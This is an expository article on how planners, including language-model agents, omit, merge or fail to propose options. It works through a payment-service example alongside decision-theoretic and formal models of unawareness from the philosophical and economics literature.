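# Unawareness and omitted options in the planning of AI agents

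## What it means for a planner to leave an option out

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, planning means working out what to do before doing it. A planner, whether a person or a program, compares courses of action and chooses one. It can compare only those it represents, and there are usually others it could take. An omitted option is a course of action that the planner could have carried out but did not include in the comparison.

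Philosophers have paid relatively little attention to how an agent's options are identified. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, divides the question of what one ought to do into identifying the options and ranking them, and remarks that almost all the work has gone into the ranking. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, similarly criticizes theories of choice for starting from a well-defined set of options and seldom explaining where it came from.

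### Decision problems and planners

Decision theorists describe a choice by its options, the states the world might be in, the outcome of each option in each state, and a number for how much the agent values each outcome. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, illustrates this with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be bad. Shaffer gives each state of the egg a probability of one half and values the outcomes as follows.

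| Act | Egg is good | Egg is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 (six-egg omelette) | 1 (no omelette, five eggs lost) | 3.5 |
| Break it into a saucer | 4 (six-egg omelette, saucer to wash) | 3 (five-egg omelette, saucer to wash) | 3.5 |
| Throw it away | 2 (five-egg omelette, good egg wasted) | 5 (five-egg omelette) | 3.5 |

The expected utility of an act is the probability of each state times the value of the outcome in that state, added up over the states: EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s). For the bowl, that is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. All three acts tie, so maximising expected utility permits any of them.

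Considering only these three acts may be too great an oversimplification, though Savage introduced them with the remark that it perhaps was not. Suppose bad eggs reliably float and the cook first lowers the egg into a glass of water. He then breaks a good egg into the bowl and throws a bad one away, which is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, minus the trouble of using the glass. Unless that trouble is large, this option beats every row of the table, and nobody could have learned that from the arithmetic on the three rows.

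A planner generates candidates, evaluates them and picks one. One that evaluates and picks flawlessly can still get a poor result if it never generated the best candidate.

Artificial agents choose actions in different ways. Some follow a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each situation. An agent that only follows a policy may not compare any actions when it acts. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. A tree search program uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead, does the same from each predicted situation, and compares the branches, of which it can usually follow only a few. A language-model agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large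 amount of text how to continue a text. The model takes the goal and the record of events so far as input and generates the next step or a whole plan. Ordinary software then runs that step, for instance as a command on a computer, and adds the result to the record.

A robot's designers usually fix its list of actions in advance. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes the common arrangement, in which the options are the robot's motor commands and a "transition model" gives the probability of each new state, given the current state and a command. The robot can learn that the command for moving left often fails on a slippery floor, but its list of commands doesn't change. A language-model agent has no such short list, because words can describe almost any course of action. Its candidates are whatever the model happens to write, and its proposal distribution is the probability that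 it writes each one.

### Merged, missing and unproposed options

Suppose an agent must restore a shop's failing payment service. It compares two options: RESTART, which stops the program and starts it again, and PATCH, which changes the code to remove the fault. The agent could patch the program by testing the change on a spare copy first, by applying it to the failing machine without testing it, or by applying it to the whole cluster of machines at once. But it does not distinguish these three methods, and lists PATCH as a single option with a single value.

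The tested patch is then a *merged* option, which the agent represents only as an undistinguished part of a coarser option. If the agent chooses PATCH, it may still test, since it has to patch in some particular way, but it never compares the tested patch with RESTART. If blind patches tend to make matters worse, they lower the value of PATCH as a whole, and the agent restarts.

However, a coarse label does not prove that a planner has left an option out. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman holds his rifle in one of thousands of slightly different positions, none of which he could name. Schwarz argues that the marksman does choose among them, because his goals and his knowledge of the wind explain why he points the rifle where he does. Similarly, if a lower routine in the service agent weighed the three ways of patching by the agent's own values,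 the agent would be comparing them, but only with one another and only after it had already preferred PATCH to RESTART.

Asking the service's owner, who may know what changed last night, is a *missing* option. It falls under neither RESTART nor PATCH, and the agent has no representation of it. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, gives a human example in which Hal asks his mother to buy him a phone in six months. If he is unsure only of the prices, he can tell her which phone to buy at which prices. But if he has never heard of phone z, he can't mention it in his instructions. Formal models of unawareness make this difference precise.

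A rollback, which means returning to the version that worked yesterday, is an *unproposed* option. The agent could express it, since it would write the right commands if an engineer asked for a rollback. But the model seldom proposes one unprompted, and this time none of its candidates was a rollback. Drawing more candidates from the same model might well produce a rollback, but it would not produce a message to the owner.

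### Rejection, prohibition and inability

Suppose the agent restarts the service without contacting the owner. It may have omitted the option of writing to her, meaning that it never considered it. But it may also have considered writing to her and rejected the option because it expected a reply to take an hour. It may have ranked the message first but refrained because its operators forbid it to contact staff at night. Or the owner may have left the company without leaving an address, in which case asking her was never an option.

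An observer who sees only the restart cannot tell these apart. Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same difficulty. *Options as mentalia* points out that an economist who concludes from sales figures that readers prefer best-sellers to other books is assuming that the readers had all those books among their options.

The same abstract uses "option omission" more broadly, to cover both a person who cannot imagine becoming a doctor and one who can imagine it but does not think it feasible for someone like herself. The second person has thought of the option and ruled it out because of a belief about her own abilities. An agent does the same when it thinks of contacting the owner but wrongly believes that it cannot send messages. It seems better to call this rejecting an option because of a false belief, since the agent needs a fact about its tools rather than a new idea.

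### What counts as an option

All this assumes that asking the owner was an option for an agent that hadn't thought of it, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. On the simplest view, an agent's options are the things it could in fact do. Hedden states this view more exactly, defining the options as a maximal set of mutually exclusive propositions, each of which the agent is able to bring about. He attributes the view to Jeffrey and David Lewis. Schwarz says in a blog post that this attribution is wrong, and the passages Hedden quotes do include a qualification, since they are about what the agent can make true "if he pleases" or "at will".

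Hedden objects to the simple view with the example of Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be the best thing she could do, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden does not think she ought to ford it. The expected utility of fording, however, leaves out the danger that should worry her most, which is that she will try and fail. Expected utility weighs each outcome by its probability *given that the agent performs the act*, and given that Jane fords the creek, the probability that she tries and fails is zero.

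Hedden therefore sets three requirements. An agent must be able to take each of her options, she must believe that she is able to, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. The third requirement rests on the idea that an agent should be in a position to know what she ought to do in light of her beliefs. If Jane can ford the creek but a twin with exactly the same mind cannot, neither can tell which twin she is. Hedden argues that only decisions meet all three requirements. Jane's options are therefore decisions, such as deciding to ford the creek or deciding to turn back, rather than the acts themselves.

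Hedden's proposal also removes an ambiguity that bears on merged options. *What Are Our Options?* makes the general point that which option is best depends on how broadly or narrowly one construes the options. Suppose a professor is invited to write an article and believes that if he accepts, he will never write it. If his options are to accept or decline, declining is better. If they are to accept and write, accept and not write, or decline, the best is to accept and write. Hedden answers that there is only one list, the decisions open to the professor now, and that given what he believes about himself, every decision to accept looks worse than declining.

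Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, starts from the same worry and ends up somewhere else. "Action omnipotence" is his name for the assumption that agents can infallibly do what they choose. Someone who would enjoy a film more than a book, but who gives even odds to a bus strike that would keep him at home, learns nothing useful from the expected value of going to the film, because that figure assumes he gets there. Pollock does not accept decisions as the remedy. Deciding to run for Congress might anger a man's wife although his actually running would not, and her anger at the decision seems irrelevant to whether he should run. He does not accept attempts either: if you believe that a wooden block has burnt up in an incinerator, nothing you could do would count as trying to paint it red. So he keeps ordinary actions as the things one chooses between and changes the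 measure. For an action A it is

P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do none of the alternatives, given that one can try A)].

Suppose you get ten dollars whatever you do. Action A would add ten more, but you have only an even chance of being able to try it. Action B would add one, and you are certain to be able to try it. A scores 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 and B scores 1 × (11 − 10) = 1, so A ranks above B, as it should. Pollock says that having no plan for an action can make an agent unable to try it, and he sets the measure to zero when there is no chance of trying. If an agent has no chance of thinking of the owner in time, then messaging her scores zero, however much good it would have done.

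Hedden's requirements are stricter and exclude the message. The agent has no beliefs about writing to the owner, so it does not believe that it can, and neither writing to her nor deciding to write is one of its options. When it restarts the service, it may well have taken the best of its options, and nobody can say that it omitted a better one. (Hedden leaves open what it takes to be able to make a decision. One account he considers, Michael Bratman's, lets an agent decide on anything that it does not believe it would fail to carry out. Read literally, that includes things the agent has never thought of, but the belief requirement still excludes them.) The requirements also exclude the tested patch, since an agent cannot decide on what it does not distinguish. The rollback probably still counts as an option, because the agent could decide on it if the idea came up. *Options as mentalia*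 excludes even the rollback, because it defines options as mental representations of courses of behaviour that agents take to be feasible for themselves. The agent never generated the rollback, so it is not an option on that definition, and the agent's list is complete whatever it contains.

This does not refute either view. Hedden asks what one can fairly expect of an agent with given beliefs, so it is reasonable for him not to count ideas the agent lacks. He also allows that the professor who rightly declines may still be at fault for his weak will, or for concluding from poor evidence that his will is weak. Similarly, one could blame a planner's design rather than its choices. But an engineer who wants to improve the planner still needs a word for what it left out, and there is no such word if every list of options is complete by definition.

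Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that an agent's options depend partly on the world outside its mind. Koon observes that any agent could have a duplicate in exactly the same mental state who dies in the next instant, for example by being hit by an unseen bus. The duplicate has no time to do anything, even decide, so it has no options. If the same mental state always meant the same options, nobody would ever have any. Similarly, if two copies of the service agent had identical memories and the machine running one of them was going to lose power in the next instant, that copy would have no options while the other still had some. This counts heavily against the claim that agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. It does not by itself refute the belief requirement, which is the one that ruled out the message to the owner.

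Schwarz accepts both objective and subjective options. An agent's objective options are the acts it can perform, and its subjective options are the descriptions under which it evaluates them. He imagines an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are A and C, where B and C are each better than A. We should not say that she ought to do C, since she is unaware of it, or B, since she cannot do it. Schwarz also proposes a condition he calls Cover. Under this condition, for anything the agent could bring about, its list must include an option that would bring that thing about if chosen. At a fork in the road, for example, a list with only the left turn fails the condition. In these terms, an omission is an objective option missing from the agent's list.

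How wide the gap is depends on what "can" means. Schwarz says that an agent can do something if some variation in its beliefs and desires would lead to a decision that brings it about, though he acknowledges that he hasn't specified how much variation is allowed. For a planner, the variation should at least include thinking of the option. If adding one line about the owner to the agent's instructions would have been enough for it to write to her, and the message would have arrived, then writing to her was available. An option in this sense is a course of action that the agent could carry out, whether or not the agent represents it. This definition doesn't settle what the agent ought to have done given its beliefs, so it is compatible with Hedden's verdict about Jane.

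### When an omission matters

Every agent omits nearly everything it could do. Schwarz notes that a hiker at a fork could also sit down and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that leaving this option out of the decision table does no harm. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) argues that no definition of an optimal plan would make finding one the aim of rational decision-making, and he treats deciding as a process that never terminates. If he is right, any planner that acts does so with an unfinished list of options, and it should not be required to complete the list.

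An omission matters when the agent would have preferred the omitted option, by its own standard, to every option it compared. Let C be the set of options the agent compared, and let V(x) be the value it gives to an option x, or would give if it represented x. Omitting o matters when V(o) is greater than V(c) for every c in C. This assumes that representing o would not change the other values, though it sometimes does. The standard is the agent's own values and its beliefs at the time, not hindsight or its operators' wishes. If the agent would have restarted the service even if it had thought of the owner, because it gives no weight to the fault coming back next week, then the omission changed nothing and the operators should examine the agent's values. If an agent values only a silent alarm and fails to think of disconnecting the alarm, the omission matters by this definition, even though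 the operators will be glad of it.

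## Unawareness as distinct from uncertainty

Economists and logicians distinguish unawareness, in which a possibility never comes to mind, from uncertainty, in which someone has a possibility in mind but doesn't know whether it is true. An agent that never thinks of writing to the owner is unaware of that option, so it has made no judgement about whether she would answer.

Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a very low probability, though the two are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same behavior. The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to one, so someone who gives zero probability to the owner having changed a setting last night gives probability one to her not having changed one, and will bet money on it. Someone who has never thought of the possibility has no such confidence that the settings are unchanged.

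Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, illustrates the difference with two maps of Australia that look the same. Both show the coastline and Sydney, and neither has a letter k on it. The key to Jiggy's map says that k stands for kangaroos, so the lack of a k means that there are none. The key to Iggy's map has no symbol for kangaroos, so his map doesn't show whether there are any. Jiggy therefore has a false belief, which evidence could correct, while Iggy lacks a distinction. Elliott argues that Iggy could not discover what he is missing by reasoning with the distinctions he already has.

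But "awareness" has several senses. Elliott lists being able to entertain a possibility, attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. The first is the weakest, since the others require it. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, illustrate a similar distinction with a Sherlock Holmes story. Inspector Gregory has not noticed that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understands the remark as soon as Holmes makes it. Like Gregory, the service agent did not think of the rollback, although it could describe it. By contrast, it cannot entertain a missing option at all, and most of the formal models are about this condition.

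### A test on choices

Unawareness would be easier to study if it showed in behaviour. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) defines it by an agent's preferences among bets. An act in this model assigns a sum of money to every state. For an event E and two acts f and g, the composite act f_E g pays what f pays in the states where E holds and what g pays everywhere else. E is *null* for an agent if changing the prizes on E never matters to the agent, who is then indifferent between f_E g and h_E g for all acts f, g and h.

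Let E be the event that the owner changed a setting. An experimenter varies the prizes that tickets pay if E is true, then the prizes they pay if E is false, and checks whether the agent ever prefers one ticket to another.

| Prizes on E matter | Prizes on not-E matter | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | is uncertain whether E |
| Yes | No | knows that E |
| No | Yes | knows that not-E |
| No | No | is unaware of E |

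An agent that gives E probability zero ignores the prizes on E but cares about those on not-E. An agent unaware of E ignores both sets of prizes, so both events are null. In ordinary decision theory, every state belongs either to E or to not-E. An agent that ignored both sets would therefore not care about money at all, since one could change the prizes on E and then those on not-E without the agent minding. Schipper avoids this conclusion by including states whose descriptions are too limited to express E. These states belong to neither event, and the unaware agent cares about the prizes attached to them.

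The test is hard to carry out because offering a bet on a changed setting requires mentioning one. Schipper concedes that a buyer may become aware of new possibilities by reading the fine print of a contract, but his definitions assume that this does not happen. They also require preferences at many different states, so an experimenter might have to make someone aware of E for one set of choices and unaware of it again for the next. If the agent is a program, the experimenter could restore a saved copy between trials, but the wording of the bet would still reveal the possibility. Schipper suggests interpreting the preferences as an observer's beliefs about what the agent would choose, which makes the test more a definition of unawareness than a procedure for detecting it.

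### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists usually model knowledge with a set Ω of *states*, each a complete description of how the world might be. An *event* E is a set of states, and its negation, ¬E, is the set of all other states. At each state the agent considers certain states possible, and it knows E if E holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E. Since K(E) is itself an event, the agent can also know K(E), and K(K(E)) is the set of states in which it does.

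An obvious way to model unawareness is to write U(E) for the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) found that, under this approach, a few reasonable-looking conditions rule out unawareness altogether. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) restates their conditions, which in a standard model amount to the following.

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) and U(E) ⊆ ¬K¬K(E). An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
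- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. The agent never knows, of a particular event, that it is unaware of that event.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- **Necessitation:** K(Ω) = Ω. In every state the agent knows the trivial event, the one that holds in all states.

The second half of plausibility separates unawareness from ordinary ignorance. An engineer who wonders whether the disk is full knows that she doesn't know, but an agent that has never thought of the disk doesn't know that it doesn't know. KU introspection is appealing because it is hard to think "I am unaware that the owner changed a setting" without thinking of the setting.

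Now take any event E. The conditions give

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K¬∅ = ¬K(Ω) = ¬Ω = ∅.

By AU introspection, U(E) is contained in U(U(E)). By the second half of plausibility, applied to U(E) instead of E, U(U(E)) is contained in ¬K¬K(U(E)). KU introspection says that K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω, and ¬K¬K(U(E)) is ¬K(Ω). By necessitation the agent knows Ω in every state, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) is therefore empty too, and the agent is never unaware of anything.

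Suppose E is again the changed setting. Under KU introspection, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of E" is true in every state. But the model has only one event that is true in every state, and the agent already knows it, perhaps as "it is raining or it is not". So the agent knows that it does not know that it is unaware of E. Under plausibility, however, an agent that is unaware of something cannot know that it does not know it.

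Dropping necessitation alone does not avoid the problem, because Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini also showed that if knowing a conjunction always means knowing both parts of it, then an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions built into the standard model. *Event sufficiency* means that if two sentences are true in exactly the same states, an agent who knows one also knows the other, and likewise for awareness. *Real states* means that the ordinary laws of logic hold at every state. Every way of avoiding the theorem's conclusion drops one of these assumptions or weakens one of the theorem's conditions.

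### Awareness sets

In 1988, the computer scientists Fagin and Halpern proposed a model that gives up event sufficiency. As Halpern and Pucella restate it in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, each world w has a set A(w) of sentences the agent is aware of. The agent knows a sentence at w if the sentence is in A(w) and is true in every world the agent considers possible.

Suppose the service agent's awareness set contains every sentence about the disk and no sentence about the settings. It can know "the disk is full or it is not" but not "the owner changed a setting or she did not", although both are true in every world. For the same reason, it cannot know "I do not know that I am unaware of a changed setting", even if that is true in every world. The theorem's reasoning therefore fails, because the agent no longer knows every sentence that is true in all worlds.

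The model's flexibility limits how much it explains. For any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness structure in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In Halpern and Pucella's construction, the agent considers no worlds possible, so every sentence counts as true in all of them and the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. If the agent must consider at least one world possible, what it knows must be consistent. Even then, the awareness set only contains the sentences the agent has in mind. A modeller who wants an agent that is aware of the disk to also be aware of the sentence "the disk is empty" must add a rule for that.

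### State spaces of differing richness

In 2006, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper proposed keeping events but using several state spaces instead of one. In Schipper's account, the spaces form a *lattice*, which orders them by how much their states can describe.

With just two facts, whether the disk is full and whether the owner changed a setting, the richest space has four states, one for each combination. Two poorer spaces have two states each, one describing only the disk and the other only the setting. The poorest space has a single state, which describes neither. A *projection* maps each state of a richer space to a state of a poorer one by dropping whatever the poorer space does not describe. An event consists of some states in one space together with all the states in richer spaces that project to them. The event that the owner changed a setting therefore has states in the setting-only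 space and the richest space, and so does its negation. Neither contains any state of the disk-only space.

In this model, an agent's actual state can belong to the richest space while the agent considers possible only states from a poorer space. Suppose the disk is fine and the owner changed a setting, but the agent considers only two states, one in which the disk is fine and one in which it isn't. The agent is uncertain about the disk and unaware of the setting.

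In a lattice, contradictions also differ in their vocabulary. "The disk is both full and not full" is a different event from "the owner both changed a setting and did not". When E is about the setting, K(U(E)) is the contradiction about the setting, and its negation is the corresponding tautology, "she changed it or she did not". An agent knows that tautology exactly when it is aware of E. The chain from the theorem then becomes

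U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(the tautology about the setting) = U(E),

which comes back to where it began and proves nothing about U(E) being empty.

The lattice model drops the real-states assumption, since some states settle neither E nor ¬E. Holliday points out that it also drops KU introspection as literally stated, because K(U(E)) is no longer the one least event. He reports the reply that the model keeps the spirit of the condition. He sees the change as more than technical, because events in a lattice no longer obey the usual laws. For example, "E, and either E or F" should be the same event as E, but in the lattice it is a different event if F brings in new vocabulary.

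### Partition models

Fritz and Lederman keep classical logic and a single state space, Ω. At each state, their model assigns the agent a partition of Ω, and the agent is aware of an event only if the event is a union of cells. They treat a partition as a question, with the cells as its complete answers and unions of cells as its partial answers. An agent attends to a question if it attends to all of its partial answers.

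Suppose the payment service has failed for exactly one of four reasons:

1. The disk is full.
2. The network is down.
3. The latest code change contains an error.
4. The owner changed a setting.

The agent's partition has three cells, {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. The agent thinks of the last cell as "a software fault" and does not distinguish state 3 from state 4. Of the 2⁴ = 16 events, it is aware of the 2³ = 8 that are unions of cells: ∅, {1}, {2}, {3, 4}, {1, 2}, {1, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4} and Ω. It can think that the network is not to blame, {1, 3, 4}, but not that the owner changed a setting, {4}, or that she did not, {1, 2, 3}, because each of these last two events contains only one of states 3 and 4.

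Suppose the agent gives the three cells probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. It then gives "the network is not to blame" a probability of 0.8 and leaves the probability of {4} undefined. A second agent distinguishes all four causes and gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0. The two agents agree on all eight events that the first is aware of. But the second gives {1, 2, 3} a probability of one, and would pay up to $100 for a ticket worth $100 unless the owner changed a setting. For the first agent, the probability that this ticket wins is undefined. Fritz and Lederman represent inattention in the same way, by restricting an agent's probabilities to the events it attends to.

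The example also shows that an agent can be aware of a conjunction without being aware of its parts. The agent is aware of {1} but not of {1, 3} or {1, 4}, even though {1} is the overlap of those two events. In words, "the disk is full" is the same event as "the disk is full or the code is faulty, and the disk is full or the owner changed a setting". Fritz and Lederman answer the objection that a person who understands a sentence with "and" in it normally understands both halves. They reply that this rule holds, if at all, for sentences. The same event can be written as a conjunction in many ways, so no particular pair of events counts as its halves.

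They also prove that no standard model can satisfy the rule. Suppose an agent is aware of some event E, and that awareness of any event brings awareness of its negation. E is the same event as "E and Ω", so by the rule the agent is aware of Ω, and therefore of its negation, ∅. But ∅ is the same event as "∅ and F" for any F, so the agent is aware of every event. This argument needs the rules to hold at only one state.

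The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini needs its conditions to hold at every state, and Fritz and Lederman see no reason why they should. Some states in a model are "real", meaning that they represent situations the model is meant to describe, while others only specify what the agent knows or is aware of. For example, an economist who models rational players who suspect each other of irrationality has to include states in which they are irrational, without predicting that they ever will be. Similarly, if an agent is unaware of E, AU introspection and plausibility imply that it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware of E. A model represents a failure to know something by including a state in which that thing is false. So it must include a state in which the agent does know that it is unaware of E, and KU introspection fails at that state.

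Fritz and Lederman construct a model of this kind with four states, of which only state 1 needs to be real. At state 1 the agent cannot rule out any of the four. At each of the others, it knows which state it is in.

| State | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

Let E be {2}. The agent is unaware of E at states 1, 3 and 4, so U(E) = {1, 3, 4}. At states 3 and 4 it knows exactly which state it is in, so it knows that it is unaware of E. Hence K(U(E)) is {3, 4} instead of ∅, and the proof cannot continue. ("Know" here doesn't require attention. Fritz and Lederman observe that you knew there were more than four stars in the universe before anyone mentioned it.) At state 1, however, all the conditions of the theorem hold and the agent is still unaware of something.

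The same model contains an agent that is aware of its own unawareness, meaning that it believes there are possibilities it has not thought of but does not know which ones. At each of the four states the agent is unaware of some event, so at state 1 it knows that there is such an event. But it does not know of any particular event that it is unaware of it. Such an event would have to separate state 3 from 4, 2 from 4, and 2 from 3, which is impossible because at least two of these three states must be both in the event or both outside it.

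Elliott reaches a similar structure from a different starting point. His "possible worlds awareness" models give each agent, at each world, a list of the propositions it believes and a list of those it is aware of. The awareness list must include everything on the belief list and be closed under negation and conjunction. If there are finitely many worlds and the awareness list is not empty, the propositions on it are exactly the unions of cells of some partition of the worlds.

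Elliott gives up a different condition depending on whether K stands for belief or knowledge. If it stands for belief, he rejects KU introspection. He imagines that philosophers have persuaded Iggy that nobody is ever really aware of any proposition. Iggy then wrongly believes that he is unaware of a proposition he has just been thinking about. This example doesn't work if K stands for knowledge, because nobody can know something false, so Elliott instead rejects the second half of plausibility.

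AU introspection may also have to be rejected, depending on how finely one distinguishes propositions. In another of Elliott's examples, an alien correctly says, in its own language, that Iggy is unaware that skirnobs, a fruit of its planet, are poisonous. Iggy can think that whatever the alien just said is true. If propositions are sets of metaphysically possible worlds, he may thereby entertain the proposition that he is unaware that skirnobs are poisonous. But he can perhaps also think of skirnobs as "the fruit the alien just mentioned", in which case he is aware of them after all. If propositions are counted this way, awareness is so easy to achieve that it loses much of its interest. Elliott finds AU introspection more defensible if two propositions count as the same only when one could tell that they are the same without evidence about the world.

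### A weaker plausibility condition

Holliday also faults plausibility, but he needs to weaken it only slightly. His model uses *partial* states, which leave open some matters that more specific states settle. His simplest example has three states. State m leaves open whether a dog barks, while the dog barks in b and does not bark in b̄. Watson is aware of all three states if the dog barks, but if it doesn't, he is aware only of m, so the distinction between barking and not barking never occurs to him.

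Watson can never know that he is unaware of the barking, because in b he is aware of it and in b̄ he cannot entertain the idea. K(U(Barks)) is therefore empty, and its negation is the trivial event, which Watson knows. This violates plausibility, since in b̄ he is unaware of U(Barks).

Holliday thinks plausibility is wrong about such cases. If nobody could know an event, then "Watson does not know it" is the trivial event. Plausibility would therefore make everyone who knows the trivial event aware of every unknowable event. He compares this to thinking that a student who is aware of a number must be aware of every other number from which one could calculate it. His replacement, *nontrivial plausibility*, keeps the first half of the condition and applies the second half only when ¬K(E) is not Ω, meaning that the agent knows E in at least one state. The condition still applies to the barking,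 which Watson knows in b. Unawareness is possible under this replacement and the theorem's other conditions.

Holliday also argues that unawareness cannot be defined in terms of knowledge and belief. An older tradition, which began with Modica and Rustichini in 1994, defines an agent as unaware of E when it does not know E and does not know that it does not know E. Holliday imagines an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when the firm is hiding its losses by fraud. The investor does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know. By this definition, he is unaware of the idea that the firm is profitable, though he firmly believes it. He may instead be unaware of the sophisticated kind of fraud that has misled him.

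### Possibilities outside the space

Partition models describe missing distinctions well. The agent that thinks only of "a software fault" has a probability for the whole cell but none for its parts. A planner that treats every way of patching as PATCH is in a similar position, which affects how it values that option. A possibility that falls outside every category the agent has in mind is harder to represent.

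Suppose there is a fifth possible cause, an attacker who is blocking payments, and the agent has never thought of attackers. If the agent is aware of {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, then it is also aware of their union and of the negation of that union, because awareness in these models is closed under negation and conjunction. That negation is {5}, so in the model the agent is aware of the attack, contrary to what we supposed. A modeller could avoid this by moving the attack into the cell for software faults, but that would misdescribe what the agent means by a software fault. The result is milder if there is also a sixth cause that the agent has never thought of, since the agent then has a cell {5, 6}, "some other cause", which it is aware of but cannot divide. Lattices have much the same feature, since a projection takes every state of a richer space to some state of the poorer one.

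One of Holliday's examples suggests a reply. A player knows that her opponent can move up or down but has no idea that he can also move to the middle. Holliday's model includes both the game she has in mind and the real game with three moves. She is aware of the real game only as the possibility of *not* playing the game she knows. Elliott's argument for closure under negation supports this treatment. He says that one cannot really understand a possibility without understanding what it would take for it not to be the case. If so, anyone who can think "one of these causes" can also think "none of these", even if they can say little about what else there might be.

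This is a reasonable answer about what an agent can think, at least if the agent has the concept of negation, but it does not settle which options a planner compares. The service agent may be able to think of doing something other than restarting or patching and still pass only RESTART and PATCH to the routine that picks the option with the higher value. Its list then fails the condition that Schwarz calls Cover, and writing to the owner is a missing option. If the list had a third entry, "do something else", writing to the owner would be a merged option, and its chance of being chosen would depend on the value the agent gave to that entry as a whole.

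## How coarse options hide better ones

The value of a coarse option depends on how the agent expects to carry it out. An agent that usually patches badly is right to give PATCH a low value, even if one way of patching is the best thing it could do.

### Averaging

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory has a rule for such cases. Divide a coarse option A into finer options A₁, …, Aₙ, such that an agent that chooses A will carry out exactly one of them. P(Aᵢ | A) is the probability that it carries out Aᵢ, given that it chooses A. Then

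V(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) V(Aᵢ).

The value of a coarse option is the average value of the finer options it includes, weighted by how likely the agent is to end up doing each.

Suppose the agent can restart the service immediately or after pending payments finish, and that both ways of restarting are worth 6. RESTART is then worth 6, whatever the probability of each way. The three ways of patching differ much more in value.

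| Way of patching | Value | Probability, given PATCH | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the change on a spare copy first | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Apply it blind to the failing machine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Apply it to the whole cluster at once | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

PATCH is worth 2.6, so the agent restarts. It gets 6 when it could have had 10, even though it has made no mistake about its values or how it tends to patch.

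The agent can't do this sum because it does not distinguish the three methods, but it may have learned a single figure for PATCH from experience. If it has patched 100 times, testing 20 times, patching blind 50 times and patching the whole cluster 30 times, the results add up to 260, or 2.6 per patch again.

The agent's choice depends heavily on how likely it is to test. The two untested methods have an average value of (0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.8 = 0.75. If q is the probability of a test and the other two methods keep their proportions, PATCH is worth 10q + 0.75(1 − q). This exceeds 6 when q is above about 0.57, so an agent that tests more often than that would choose PATCH from the same two-item list.

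### Splitting the option

Now suppose someone mentions testing, and the agent splits PATCH into patching with a test and patching without one. The first is worth 10 and the second 0.75, so the agent tests the change and applies it, even though it has learned nothing new about the payment service.

Other splits would not have helped, because the agent would still have restarted. If it separates only the cluster-wide patch, that option is worth 2 and the remaining option, which mixes tested and blind patches, is worth 2 / 0.7, or about 2.9. If it separates only the blind patch, the two options are worth 0 and 5.2. Splitting an option cannot lower the value of the best item on the list, because an average never exceeds its largest term, but it may not raise that value enough to change the choice.

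The loss from leaving options unsplit has a limit. Let o be the best of all the fine options, A the coarse option that contains it, and B the coarse option that the agent chooses. The agent chose B over A, or B is A, so V(B) is at least V(A). Hence

V(o) − V(B) ≤ V(o) − V(A).

The loss is at most the value of the best option minus the average of its cell, which here is 10 − 2.6 = 7.4. The actual loss was only 4 because restarting was worth 6. If restarting had been worth 1, the agent would have chosen PATCH, carried it out in its usual way, and lost the full 7.4 on average.

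The bound also equals (1 − p)(V(o) − r), where p is the probability that the agent carries out A in the best way and r is the average value of the other ways. In the example, this is 0.8 × 9.25 = 7.4. The bound is small when the other ways are almost as good as the best one, or when the agent would nearly always use the best one. If the three ways of patching were worth 10, 9 and 9, PATCH would be worth 9.2, and the agent could lose at most 0.8 by not telling them apart.

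The bound assumes that the agent's averages are right. If the agent overrates RESTART, it can lose more. The bound also covers only merged options, and writing to the owner is part of neither RESTART nor PATCH. If a message to her were worth 50, the agent would lose 44 by restarting, however similar the values within each of its options were.

### Best-case, worst-case and interval valuation

An agent could also value a coarse option by the best or the worst way of carrying it out, or keep the whole range.

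| Rule | RESTART | PATCH | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 2.6 | Restart |
| Best case | 6 | 10 | Patch |
| Worst case | 6 | 0 | Restart |
| Interval | 6 | 0 to 10 | No verdict |

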